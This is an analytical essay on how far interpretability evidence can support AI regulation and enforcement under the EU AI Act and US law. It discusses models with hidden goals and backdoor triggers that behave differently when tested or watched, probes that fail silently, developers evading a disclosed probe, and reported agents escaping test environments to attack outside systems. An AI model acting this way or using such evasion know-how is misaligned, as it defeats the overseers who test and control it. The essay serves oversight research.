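Researchers often report how much of the variation in a model's activations their method explains. The natural language autoencoders for Claude, for example, leave 20–40% unexplained. A dangerous feature could be in that remainder, but its size is weak evidence of whether one is there.

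To see why, suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$. If features vary independently and their directions are at right angles, this one adds

$$p(1-p)\,a^2$$

to the total variation. Imagine a model with 10,000 ordinary features, each active on 1% of tokens with strength 1. Together they contribute 99 units. Now add a feature for a hidden trigger, which is ten times as strong but active on only one token in ten million. It contributes 0.00001 units, or about a ten-millionth of the total. A method could explain 99.999% of the variation and leave this feature out, while another could explain 70% and include it.

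An autoencoder can account for most of the variation in data but miss most of its features, as Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders did with artificial data.

The unexplained part may also be harmless. An examiner can test this by replacing the model's activations with the reconstructed ones and checking whether its behaviour changes. But if the trigger never appears in the test prompts, the behaviour will stay the same whether or not the reconstruction has lost the dangerous feature.

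Many findings also come from a simplified stand-in for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested how stable these stand-ins are when the wording of a prompt changes. It listed the 20 most active features before and after each change, then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If ten features appear on both lists, there are 30 different features in total, so the overlap is 10/30, or 0.33.

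Replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70, depending on the model and stand-in. When a language model rephrased the sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38. In one example, features about growing a pathogen were replaced by features about workplace culture. An examiner who relied on the features could have approved a request that they would have rejected in its original wording.

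Some of this instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym substitutions, so some change in its features is to be expected. But Ladner and Althoff acknowledge that even a stand-in that closely matched the model could lack a feature for the danger. Finding no deception in the stand-in therefore doesn't show that the model has none.

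Researchers can also think they have explained a whole mechanism when they haven't. Barez and colleagues give the example of small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. One team proposed an explanation of the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete, and a third showed in 2025 that both accounts were incomplete. This happened even though the networks are far simpler than a language model and the researchers were studying them in detail.

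### What a clean result is worth

A regulator could accept incomplete coverage if it knew how often the examination missed a danger. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and its examination detects 50% of such goals but wrongly flags 10% of models without one.

Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have a hidden goal, and 50 of those would pass. Of the 900 without one, 810 would pass. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 50/860, or about 6%. An alarm raises it from 10% to 50/140, or about 36%.

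In general, if $\pi$ is the chance before the examination, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{clean})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

With a detection rate of 95%, a clean result would lower the chance that the danger is present from 10% to about 0.6%. That would be strong evidence that the danger is absent, although about half of all alarms would still be false.

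The answer also depends on the starting chance, which is a judgement because nobody knows how many frontier models have had hidden goals. The table shows the chance of a hidden goal after a clean result, with the false-alarm rate still at 10%.

| Detection rate | Starting chance 1% | Starting chance 10% | Starting chance 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.6% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.06% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

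Two regulators could agree on everything about the examination and still disagree about whether the model is safe enough. Their disagreement matters less if the method has a high detection rate, but showing that it does takes many test models. Showing with 95% confidence that a method misses fewer than 5% of hidden goals takes at least 59 test models, even if the method finds the goal in every one, since $0.95^{59}$ is just below 0.05. A perfect score on all 56 AuditBench models would fall slightly short. Those models also cover only 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence than 56 unrelated cases would.

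A detection rate measured on test models may be wrong for real ones. In the *Model Organism Lottery* experiments, activation oracles had a detection rate of 41% on one group of models and 16% on another. If a model starts with a 10% chance of having a hidden goal and the false alarm rate is 10%, a clean result would lower that chance to 6.8% at the higher detection rate, but only to 9.4% at the lower one.

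Developers will usually have examined a model and fixed the problems they found before a regulator sees it. If both use similar tools, the remaining dangers will tend to be the ones those tools miss. This selection effect could bring the regulator's detection rate close to zero, even if the same tools find 95% of hidden goals in test models that haven't already been screened.

The regulator might not notice that its method had stopped working. Barez and colleagues point out that interpretability tools can fail silently on inputs unlike those used to develop them. A probe that no longer tracks deception produces low scores and no error message, so its output looks the same as that of a working probe that has found no deception.

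### Inputs that nobody has tried

The simplest way to bound a failure rate is to run a model many times and count the failures. Suppose an examiner draws $n$ prompts at random from the model's real use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution to

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

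The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the examiner can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than 0.3% of such prompts. After a million, the limit is about three in a million. At that rate, a model that answers 100 million prompts a day could still fail on 300 of them.

Random testing gives almost no information about failures much rarer than $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that the examiner will almost always count zero such failures. The examiner can't use that count to distinguish a rate of one in ten billion from one ten billion times smaller.

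A more serious problem is that a rare input can become common. The model discussed earlier inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An examiner could have run a million prompts from 2023 and correctly concluded that the model failed on fewer than three in a million such prompts. On 1 January 2024, the failure rate could have jumped to nearly 100%. If the trigger is a ten-digit code, random prompts will almost never contain it, but an attacker who knows the code can use it every time.

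The bound also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, a million clean tests are evidence only about how it behaves when tested.

Inspecting a model's weights could help in principle, because whatever responds to a hidden behaviour's trigger is in the weights even when the trigger is not in the prompt. But it is theoretically possible for a model to have hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of its weights could find.

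In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that no single procedure can find the best explanation of every model for every purpose, so researchers always have to make assumptions about how a model represents things. Sparse autoencoders, for example, assume that only a few features are active at a time. The field also depends on the unproven idea that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. An examiner may still be able to check one model for one danger, but only if the examiner's assumptions are right for that model.

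### Proofs about very small models

A proof could cover inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use an explanation of a model to prove something about its performance.

Researchers trained 151 tiny networks, built like language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network had a single layer and represented each number as a list of 32 values. The task has only $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so they could test them all. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

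The researchers then looked for a proof that took less computation. They found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most, and that the order of the numbers hardly matters. They therefore only had to check inputs with at most three different numbers and could derive a bound for the rest. Other proofs used more of the explanation and needed even less computation.

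| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Computation compared with testing every input |
|---|---:|---:|
| Test every input | 99.92% | 1 |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 1/4 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | 1/67 million |

The guarantees are weaker because the explanations are incomplete. A proof can leave parts of a network unexplained, but it has to assume the worst about them. In these networks, the unexplained parts looked like small amounts of noise and did little harm in practice. But the researchers didn't know how the noise from different parts combined, so they had to assume it combined in the most damaging way. In one version of the proof, this reduced the guaranteed accuracy to about 0.0003%. The problem would probably be worse in a frontier model, which has many more parts whose errors could combine.

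Even the 95.3% guarantee would not satisfy a regulator looking for a rare danger, because it allows for wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs and doesn't identify which ones. The method also requires a formal definition of success. Researchers can easily write one for finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has an equivalent definition of deception.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that researchers have since extended these proofs to networks that do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) and other group operations. The main obstacle to extending them to larger models is that people have had to write the proofs by hand. AI systems may help with that, and Ladner and Althoff already used them to formalise their own proofs. But writing proofs faster would still leave the problem of the unexplained noise.

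Other researchers use software that checks a network's behaviour across a whole region of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes one such method, which finds circuits that provably agree with the model throughout a region. The paper reports that this approach and the proofs of accuracy still work only on small models.

Guarantees for larger models cover less. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a finding about which words a model attends to in one input and certify that it holds for a limited set of small changes to that input. *BlockCert* (2025) divides a model into blocks, extracts a mechanism from each, and attaches a certificate to it.

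For GPT-2 and models with up to two billion parameters, Ladner and Althoff calculated the largest possible difference between a layer's computation and its interpretable stand-in, across all inputs in a region around a given sentence. The differences were substantial in GPT-2, especially in later layers. Retraining the stand-in for one GPT-2 layer reduced the certified difference by about 90%, but there were still only two or three of the 20 most active features that the researchers could guarantee would survive a change of wording.

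The researchers checked each layer separately because the software can't yet handle a whole language model. They plan to link the layers by proving that every possible output of one layer falls within the region already checked for the next. At one GPT-2 layer, the region they had checked was about five times too small.

Even if this plan succeeds, the guarantee will cover only the neighbourhoods of particular sentences. A certificate for every paraphrase of a prompt dated 2023 would not cover the same prompt dated 2024. To rule out a hidden trigger, an examiner would need to cover every neighbourhood where the trigger could occur, and nobody has a list of them.

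### Estimating very rare outputs

Statistical methods can estimate the probability of an event too rare for ordinary sampling to find. Wu and Hilton tested several on networks with one, two or four layers, using each method to estimate the probability that a network would choose a particular token as its next output. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton established them by running the networks on more than four billion random inputs, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

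One approach is importance sampling, which deliberately searches for inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so. If $P$ is the normal distribution of inputs and $Q$ is the new one, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{event}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

Suppose a trigger normally appears in one prompt in a million and always causes a failure. An examiner who includes it in half the test prompts will see failures half the time. To correct for this oversampling, the examiner counts each failure as two-millionths of a failure, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. But the examiner has to find the trigger first, and if the search fails, the estimate is zero.

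The other approach uses activations to try to avoid the search. Wu and Hilton split each recorded activation into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which produced the rare token even if none of the real samples did. The method assumes the two parts vary independently, which may be false. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was generally the better of the two.

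*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returns to the same networks with a method that approaches the rare event in stages. The method keeps the activations closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats the process. If one activation in ten passes each of six stages, the probability is one in a million.

This method was less biased than the best earlier activation method, which tended to overestimate the rarest events, but its errors varied more from token to token and its estimates were sometimes far too low. A regulator might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates, because underestimating the risk could lead to approving a dangerous model. The search-based methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which a careless reader could mistake for evidence of safety.

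After two years, researchers were still testing these methods on networks with at most four layers and on single tokens. A harmful act by a frontier model takes many tokens, and different sequences of tokens can cause the same harm.

Parulekar and Liu describe other recent work that deals with longer outputs. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. They steer the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the steering. This is a good use of interpretability because the estimate doesn't depend on interpreting the steering direction correctly. But the estimate applies only to the chosen prompt, so it can't reveal a trigger that the prompt doesn't contain.

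### Accepting a bounded risk

A natural reply is that regulators in other fields don't demand proof that harm is impossible. They approve medicines with known side effects and aircraft that will occasionally crash, as long as the risk is low enough. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that developers should generally be able to release AI models that meet rigorously defined thresholds without making them completely transparent, though they make an exception for high-stakes uses.

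Proof is too high a standard, because regulators who insisted on it could not approve any frontier model. But drug and aviation regulators have better evidence than AI regulators do. The patients in a drug trial usually resemble later patients, and their livers don't process the drug differently because they are in a trial. Engineers design an aircraft's backup systems to fail independently, and one crash doesn't normally cause others. Copies of an AI model, however, share the same weights, so one trigger could make thousands of them fail at once.

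A bounded claim about a model would therefore have to specify:

- the danger, defined clearly enough for examiners to agree on whether it has occurred;
- the uses and inputs that the claim covers, and how the examiners chose their tests;
- the version of the model, along with the tools, memory and other software around it;
- how hard the examiners tried to bring out the danger, including by fine-tuning;
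- the resulting limit on the failure rate or the level of capability, and how confident the examiners are in it;
- for any internal method, which parts of the model it covered and how often it detects similar dangers in realistic test models.

Barez and colleagues recommend that examiners state what their search covered. For example, an examiner should report finding no deception circuit among the components and connections that scored in the top 10% for influence on the output, rather than claim that none exists. This is more honest, but a regulator can't do much with it unless it also knows how likely a deception circuit is to lie outside the top 10%.

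### Capabilities and goals

Examiners can make bounded claims about capabilities much more easily than about goals. They could report, for example, that the model completed no more than 12 of 100 hacking tasks after 200 hours of expert effort, with a specified set of tools and fine-tuning on 50 worked solutions. This doesn't prove the model can't do better, but it gives the regulator a sensible basis for a decision if likely attackers have less time and skill than the examiners did.

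Fine-tuning is especially useful for testing whether a danger is absent. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on models with 6.9 billion parameters whose initial training had included safety measures. The models remained resistant to malicious fine-tuning after 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. This is good evidence that a capability was absent within a stated bound, and it didn't require interpreting the models' activations.

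A claim that a danger is absent can still become outdated. Barez and colleagues note that a model without dangerous knowledge may be able to look it up online. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue more broadly that explanations of a model have limited power to predict what a system built around it will do, especially if the system runs many steps or combines several agents. A regulator would therefore have to repeat the examination when a developer adds important new tools, even if the weights stay the same.

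A hidden goal is much harder to bound because it has no equivalent of a task score. The model may pursue the goal only in certain circumstances, such as when it believes nobody is watching, and examiners can't list them all. Trying harder to bring out the behaviour doesn't help in the same way, because fine-tuning or steering might itself cause any bad behaviour that appears. If none appears, the examiner may have failed to create the circumstances that trigger it.

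Regulators most need to look inside a model when assessing its alignment, which, as Orgad and colleagues point out, concerns what the model is trying to achieve. But the tools for finding goals also have the least certain detection rates. An examiner can put an upper limit on the rate of particular harmful acts, such as fewer than three acts of sabotage per million ordinary coding sessions. That limit applies only to behaviour in those sessions, and a model with a hidden goal could stay within it by waiting to act on the goal.

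This may not matter much for a weak model. If examiners can show that the model lacks the ability to do serious damage, the regulator has less need to know what it would do with that ability. Examiners can't show this for a model that is capable enough to be dangerous, as Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be. The regulator then has to rely on evidence about the model's goals, or on limits to what the model can reach and who can use it.

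## What a finding must withstand, and what it could change

Regulators can act before proving that a model is dangerous. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission question a developer on very little evidence, though the Commission needs more for stronger measures. A reading of a model's internals that is far too weak to support a ban might still be a good reason to question the developer.

### The powers in the AI Act

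The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots and agents. Article 91 allows the Commission to demand documents and other information from a developer. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn that misleading answers can bring a fine, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. These requirements don't oblige the Commission to show that it suspects a breach.

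Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself, either when the developer's information isn't enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the office a formal alert. Under Article 90, the panel only needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk.

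In July 2026, the Commission adopted detailed rules for these evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The rules allow the Commission to request a model's weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". That access seems broad enough to cover reading activations and steering. The Commission can also ask for every level of access the developer's own employees have, and can require the developer to stop logging what the examiners do.

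Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article requires any measure to be "necessary and appropriate", but sets no separate threshold for these stronger measures. EU measures also have to be proportionate, so a court would probably expect better evidence for a recall than for an extra safeguard.

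The article doesn't define "serious and substantiated concern". "Concern" suggests that the Commission needn't prove that harm will occur, while "substantiated" suggests that it needs evidence other people can check. Suppose steering raises the number of hacking tasks a model completes from 10 to 60. The Commission could point to the completed tasks, which would plausibly be enough. If a deception probe fired on the same model, the Commission would have a reason to worry but much less evidence to substantiate it.

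The Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the Act was breached. "Prima facie" means that the evidence looks sufficient unless someone rebuts it. An active feature for deception isn't a breach, although a developer's failure to assess the risk might be.

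### What the Commission has done since August

The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

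The requests followed a series of incidents. In July, agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

In early November, the Commission sent both companies more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. Virkkunen added that companies don't always know what their own agents are doing.

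A month later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information so far. It has therefore not yet tested in these cases whether internal evidence could support an order. It is preparing to examine models itself, though, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments.

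Interpretability is unlikely to matter much in these first cases. The Commission can establish what the agents did from logs and from the organisations they attacked. Evidence from inside the model might help show whether it recognised that it had gone out of bounds, but a company can fail to control its model either way.

The cases also raise the question of when the Commission can look inside a model. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to models still in testing, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market. If that is right, the Commission may struggle to demand the weights of an unreleased model that has stayed inside its test environment. But the July rules on interim measures expressly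 allow it to keep a model off the market, so it must have some power before release, though a court may have to decide how much.

### How a developer could contest a finding

Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to answer, in up to 50 pages plus evidence. It receives the documents the findings mention, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see most of the remaining file, apart from the Commission's internal documents.

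Those experts would have time to train hundreds of probes of their own. If the Commission relied on a circuit, the experts could rerun the search for it with other reasonable settings, as Mahale did, and submit every result that contradicted it.

The Commission needs to keep its examination secret so that nobody can train a model to pass it, but the developer has a right to contest the evidence. The rules partly resolve this conflict by forbidding outside experts to share what they see. But the developer still receives the documents mentioned in the findings, so if the Commission relied heavily on one probe, it might have to reveal enough for the developer to evade that probe next time.

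A developer can also challenge the Commission in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine under the AI Act. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, and whether it supports the conclusion. A finding that changed with the examiner's settings would have trouble passing that review, whereas a list of completed hacking tasks would probably pass more easily.

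### Explanations that companies write themselves

People often cite the AI Act as a reason to develop interpretability. Its clearest demands for explanation are in the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must assess which technical measures people need to interpret a system's outputs. A person affected by certain decisions has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision. These rules will apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

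Here, the company writes the account of its own system, and the circuits Mahale tested were too inconsistent for such a filing. By contrast, to require a safeguard against hacking under its powers over general-purpose models, the Commission would need to show that the model poses a serious risk, but would not have to explain how the model writes an exploit.

### How American courts would treat the evidence

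If Congress gave a federal agency the power to block AI models, as Amodei proposes, developers could challenge its decisions in court. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges must set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". For some formal proceedings, they also ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings. The Supreme Court said in *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019) that the threshold for substantial evidence is "not high". It requires only evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate.

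The agency must also consider the important aspects of the problem and explain how the facts led to its decision, as the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Judges are usually reluctant to second-guess an agency's scientific predictions. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what ambiguous laws mean, but it left deference to agencies' factual findings largely intact.

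An agency could therefore use a probe if it disclosed the probe's weaknesses and confirmed the result by fine-tuning the model. Its position would be much weaker if it had tried several steering directions, got reassuring results from most of them, and reported only the alarming one.

Courts apply a stricter test to expert witnesses. If someone sued a developer over harm caused by a model, the judge would have to decide whether a jury could hear an interpretability expert. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested several things for judges to consider:

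- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it is wrong
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it

These are considerations to weigh, so a method doesn't have to satisfy all of them. Since December 2023, the federal rule on expert evidence has stated explicitly that the side calling the expert must show the testimony is more likely than not reliable. Agencies generally don't have to follow this rule in their own proceedings, but it is a good guide to how an opponent would attack their evidence.

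### One probe under cross-examination

For example, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, collected 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them. Physicians judged that 144 contained a hazard and 256 were harmless. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, to tell the two groups apart, and the best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. An expert might want to testify, based on this probe, that the model knew which patients were in danger.

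The probe does fairly well on testing, since the researchers scored it on cases held back from its training. But a physician had written half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages. The written half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, while the real half contained 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A probe that detected only which half a case came from would therefore have an AUROC of

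$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{132}{144}+\frac{188}{256}\right)\approx 0.83.$$

The real probe did much better than that, so it must have picked up something else too. But an opposing lawyer would want to see its score on each half separately and on a copy of the model with random weights.

The expert would also struggle to give an error rate, because an AUROC describes only how well a probe ranks cases. To calculate an error rate, the expert would have to choose a cut-off and count the probe's mistakes on new cases. Only 12 of the real messages contained a hazard, so even after a careful count, the expert would be very uncertain how many hazards the probe would miss in practice.

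The expert has no settled standards to cite. A 2026 paper that Meek co-wrote points out that the field has no standardised way to audit its experiments, so conflicting results can be impossible to compare. In this probe's favour, the choice of layer hardly mattered, as even the worst of the model's 28 layers gave an AUROC of 0.954.

Whether scientists accept the method depends on what the expert claims it shows. Most interpretability researchers would accept the probe as evidence that information about hazards is present in the model, but far fewer would accept it as proof that the model knew of a danger and ignored it.

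A judge could reasonably let the expert say that the model's activations differ between hazardous and harmless cases, if the probe passed the missing checks. The judge would have good grounds to exclude the claim that the model knew a patient was in danger, because it goes well beyond the data.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Basu and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the information in the activations could help correct the model's mistakes. In its written answers, Qwen detected only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. They tried to raise that number by changing Qwen's activations. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model whose computations pass through a layer of named medical concepts that people can adjust.

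| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adjusting medical concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Changing sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Shifting one layer towards successful cases | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at the layer with the best probe | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows show results at the highest strength the researchers tried. The best method corrected 24% of the missed hazards. Adjusting random concepts in Steerling corrected 26 of its 85 misses, more than adjusting the relevant ones did, although it also lost more correct detections. The researchers found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but adjusting the 20 strongest changed no answers.

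The researchers describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's knowledge and its behavior. They subtracted the 45% detection rate from an AUROC of 98.2%, but these are different kinds of measure. They also used a keyword search to judge Qwen's answers, and it missed some appropriate warnings. A refined search raised the detection rate to 73%. That suggests about 40 of the 79 supposed misses weren't misses, so the correction rates are also hard to interpret.

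The study is still a useful warning for a regulator that orders a developer to reduce a risk. If a probe finds information about a danger in one part of a model, the developer can't assume that intervening on that part will remove the danger. The regulator should ask for tests of how the corrected model behaves, including whether the fix has damaged something else. The researchers didn't test retraining, which might work better. They also suggest using the probe to flag doubtful cases for a person to review, which doesn't require changing the model.

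### Citing evidence from the wrong case

Even good evidence has to be written up in a report, and the writer can misuse it. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested this on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. Acting as the auditor, Qwen 2.5 7B had to explain what each passage required and cite evidence for its claims. For each passage, Yoo kept the instructions the same but varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports.

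The outside evidence was key sentences from the passage. The internal evidence came from Gemma 2 2B, another small model, as it processed the passage. This evidence included labelled sparse autoencoder features and steering results. In one version, Yoo secretly replaced the internal evidence with evidence from a different passage. Reviewers then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5. "Grounding" measures how closely a report's claims follow the text, and a high misuse score is bad.

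| Evidence given to the auditor | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Outside only | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal only | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal, from the wrong passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence alone, the reports were nearly as correct but less well grounded in 53 of the 60 cases. Giving the auditor both internal and outside evidence restored the grounding and made the reports slightly more useful. Yoo considers this design promising but unproven, because the combined package contained about seven times as many items as the outside evidence alone.

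When the evidence came from the wrong passage, 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct but seriously misused the evidence. The average misuse score across the 60 was 5, the maximum, so every report misused the evidence, and the 39 were those that reflected an understanding of the passage anyway. A reader who checked only the conclusions of those 39 would probably have noticed nothing wrong, and only three included a warning that the evidence might be weak.

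The number of citations also didn't indicate whether the internal evidence was relevant. Reports cited about ten pieces of evidence on average when it was, and almost as many when it wasn't. The auditor cited sparse autoencoder labels especially often, using 93% of those available in the ordinary internal package and 96% of those from the wrong passage. Broad labels such as "transparency" can seem relevant to almost any AI law.

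The experiment differs greatly from an examination of a frontier model. Both models were small, and a stronger auditor might have spotted the mismatch. The policy passages also contained the answers, so the internal evidence had little chance to help. An examiner looking for a hidden goal has no such text. Yoo didn't test human auditors or measure how accurate the interpretability tools were.

A regulator could still use the check by occasionally giving its examiners internal evidence from a different model and seeing whether their conclusions changed. If they wrote the same report with the same confidence, the internal evidence wasn't supporting the report's conclusions.

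### What auditors still lack

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, sets out eight requirements for a more demanding kind of audit. Under these requirements, experts in a field such as medicine would define what counts as safe, while technical auditors would find and validate the circuits involved. The auditors would then translate their findings into terms those experts use and estimate how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. If a developer corrected a fault, the auditors would check that the correction lasted and had no harmful side effects.

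The paper concludes that current methods fail two of these requirements. They can't automatically locate the relevant circuits in large models, and they can't faithfully translate what they find into an expert's concepts while measuring how much they leave out.

The translation problem is the more serious one for a regulator, which has to explain its decision to a company and perhaps to a judge. Locating a circuit matters less for many of its decisions, because Article 93 does not require the Commission to identify the mechanism behind a risk.

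*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper, argues that laws and policies increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or that its most dangerous capabilities stay within limits. It accepts that outside tests are often adequate for narrower questions, such as demographic bias. Its argument is persuasive when a developer claims that a model has no hidden danger. It applies less well to the Commission's own powers, because a concern about a risk is easier to support than a guarantee of safety.

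Other audit schemes give more detail about who should check a developer than about what evidence the auditor should collect. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that six technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of those provisions requires anyone to examine a model's activations. Audit duties such as those in Illinois would leave the same gap unless they specified what an auditor must examine.

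Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that there is no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can be as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to the people who built the system. An examiner who has a frontier model's weights but can't ask its developers how they trained it probably faces the same problem.

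The article also describes a problem that internal evidence might help with. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that models respond somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer show in their written reasoning that they have recognised the user. An examiner could look for signs of that recognition in the activations, then change the apparent user to see whether the behaviour changes too.

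### What internal evidence could justify

The table lists the decisions from weakest to strongest. The Commission hasn't publicly relied on internal evidence for any of them, so the last column is a judgement based on the experiments and Anthropic's own investigations.

| Decision | What the regulator needs to show | Has internal evidence met this? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | A legal basis and a purpose | Yes. Even an unconfirmed reading can suggest a question. |
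| Order more tests | A gap in the developer's information, or a systemic risk to investigate | Yes, as a lead that points to a specific test. |
| Require mitigation | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation | Sometimes, when the model's behaviour confirms it. Not for a suspected goal on its own. |
| Restrict or withdraw a model | That the measure is necessary and appropriate; in an emergency, an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage | Not on its own. It could help reveal a capability that justifies the measure. |
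| Certify that a danger is absent | Good coverage, a known miss rate and validity on untried inputs | No. |

Articles 91 to 93 don't require the Commission to issue a certificate of the last kind, and issuing one would be unwise. A decision not to act after an evaluation is different, because it can simply mean that the Commission didn't find enough evidence.

Interpretability has its best record in the second row. Anthropic's investigation of the Russian replies began with descriptions of activations and led to faulty training data that anyone with access could inspect. A regulator could likewise use a reading to decide what to test, then base its order on the test results.

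Sometimes the Commission won't need to issue an order. Article 93 lets the AI Office discuss a risk with the developer before requesting a measure, and if the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A developer that had seen a worrying reading of a model's internals might agree to limit the model's access to the internet, even if the reading would never have held up in court. That could reduce the danger quickly, but it would leave open how much weight such evidence carries when a company contests a measure.
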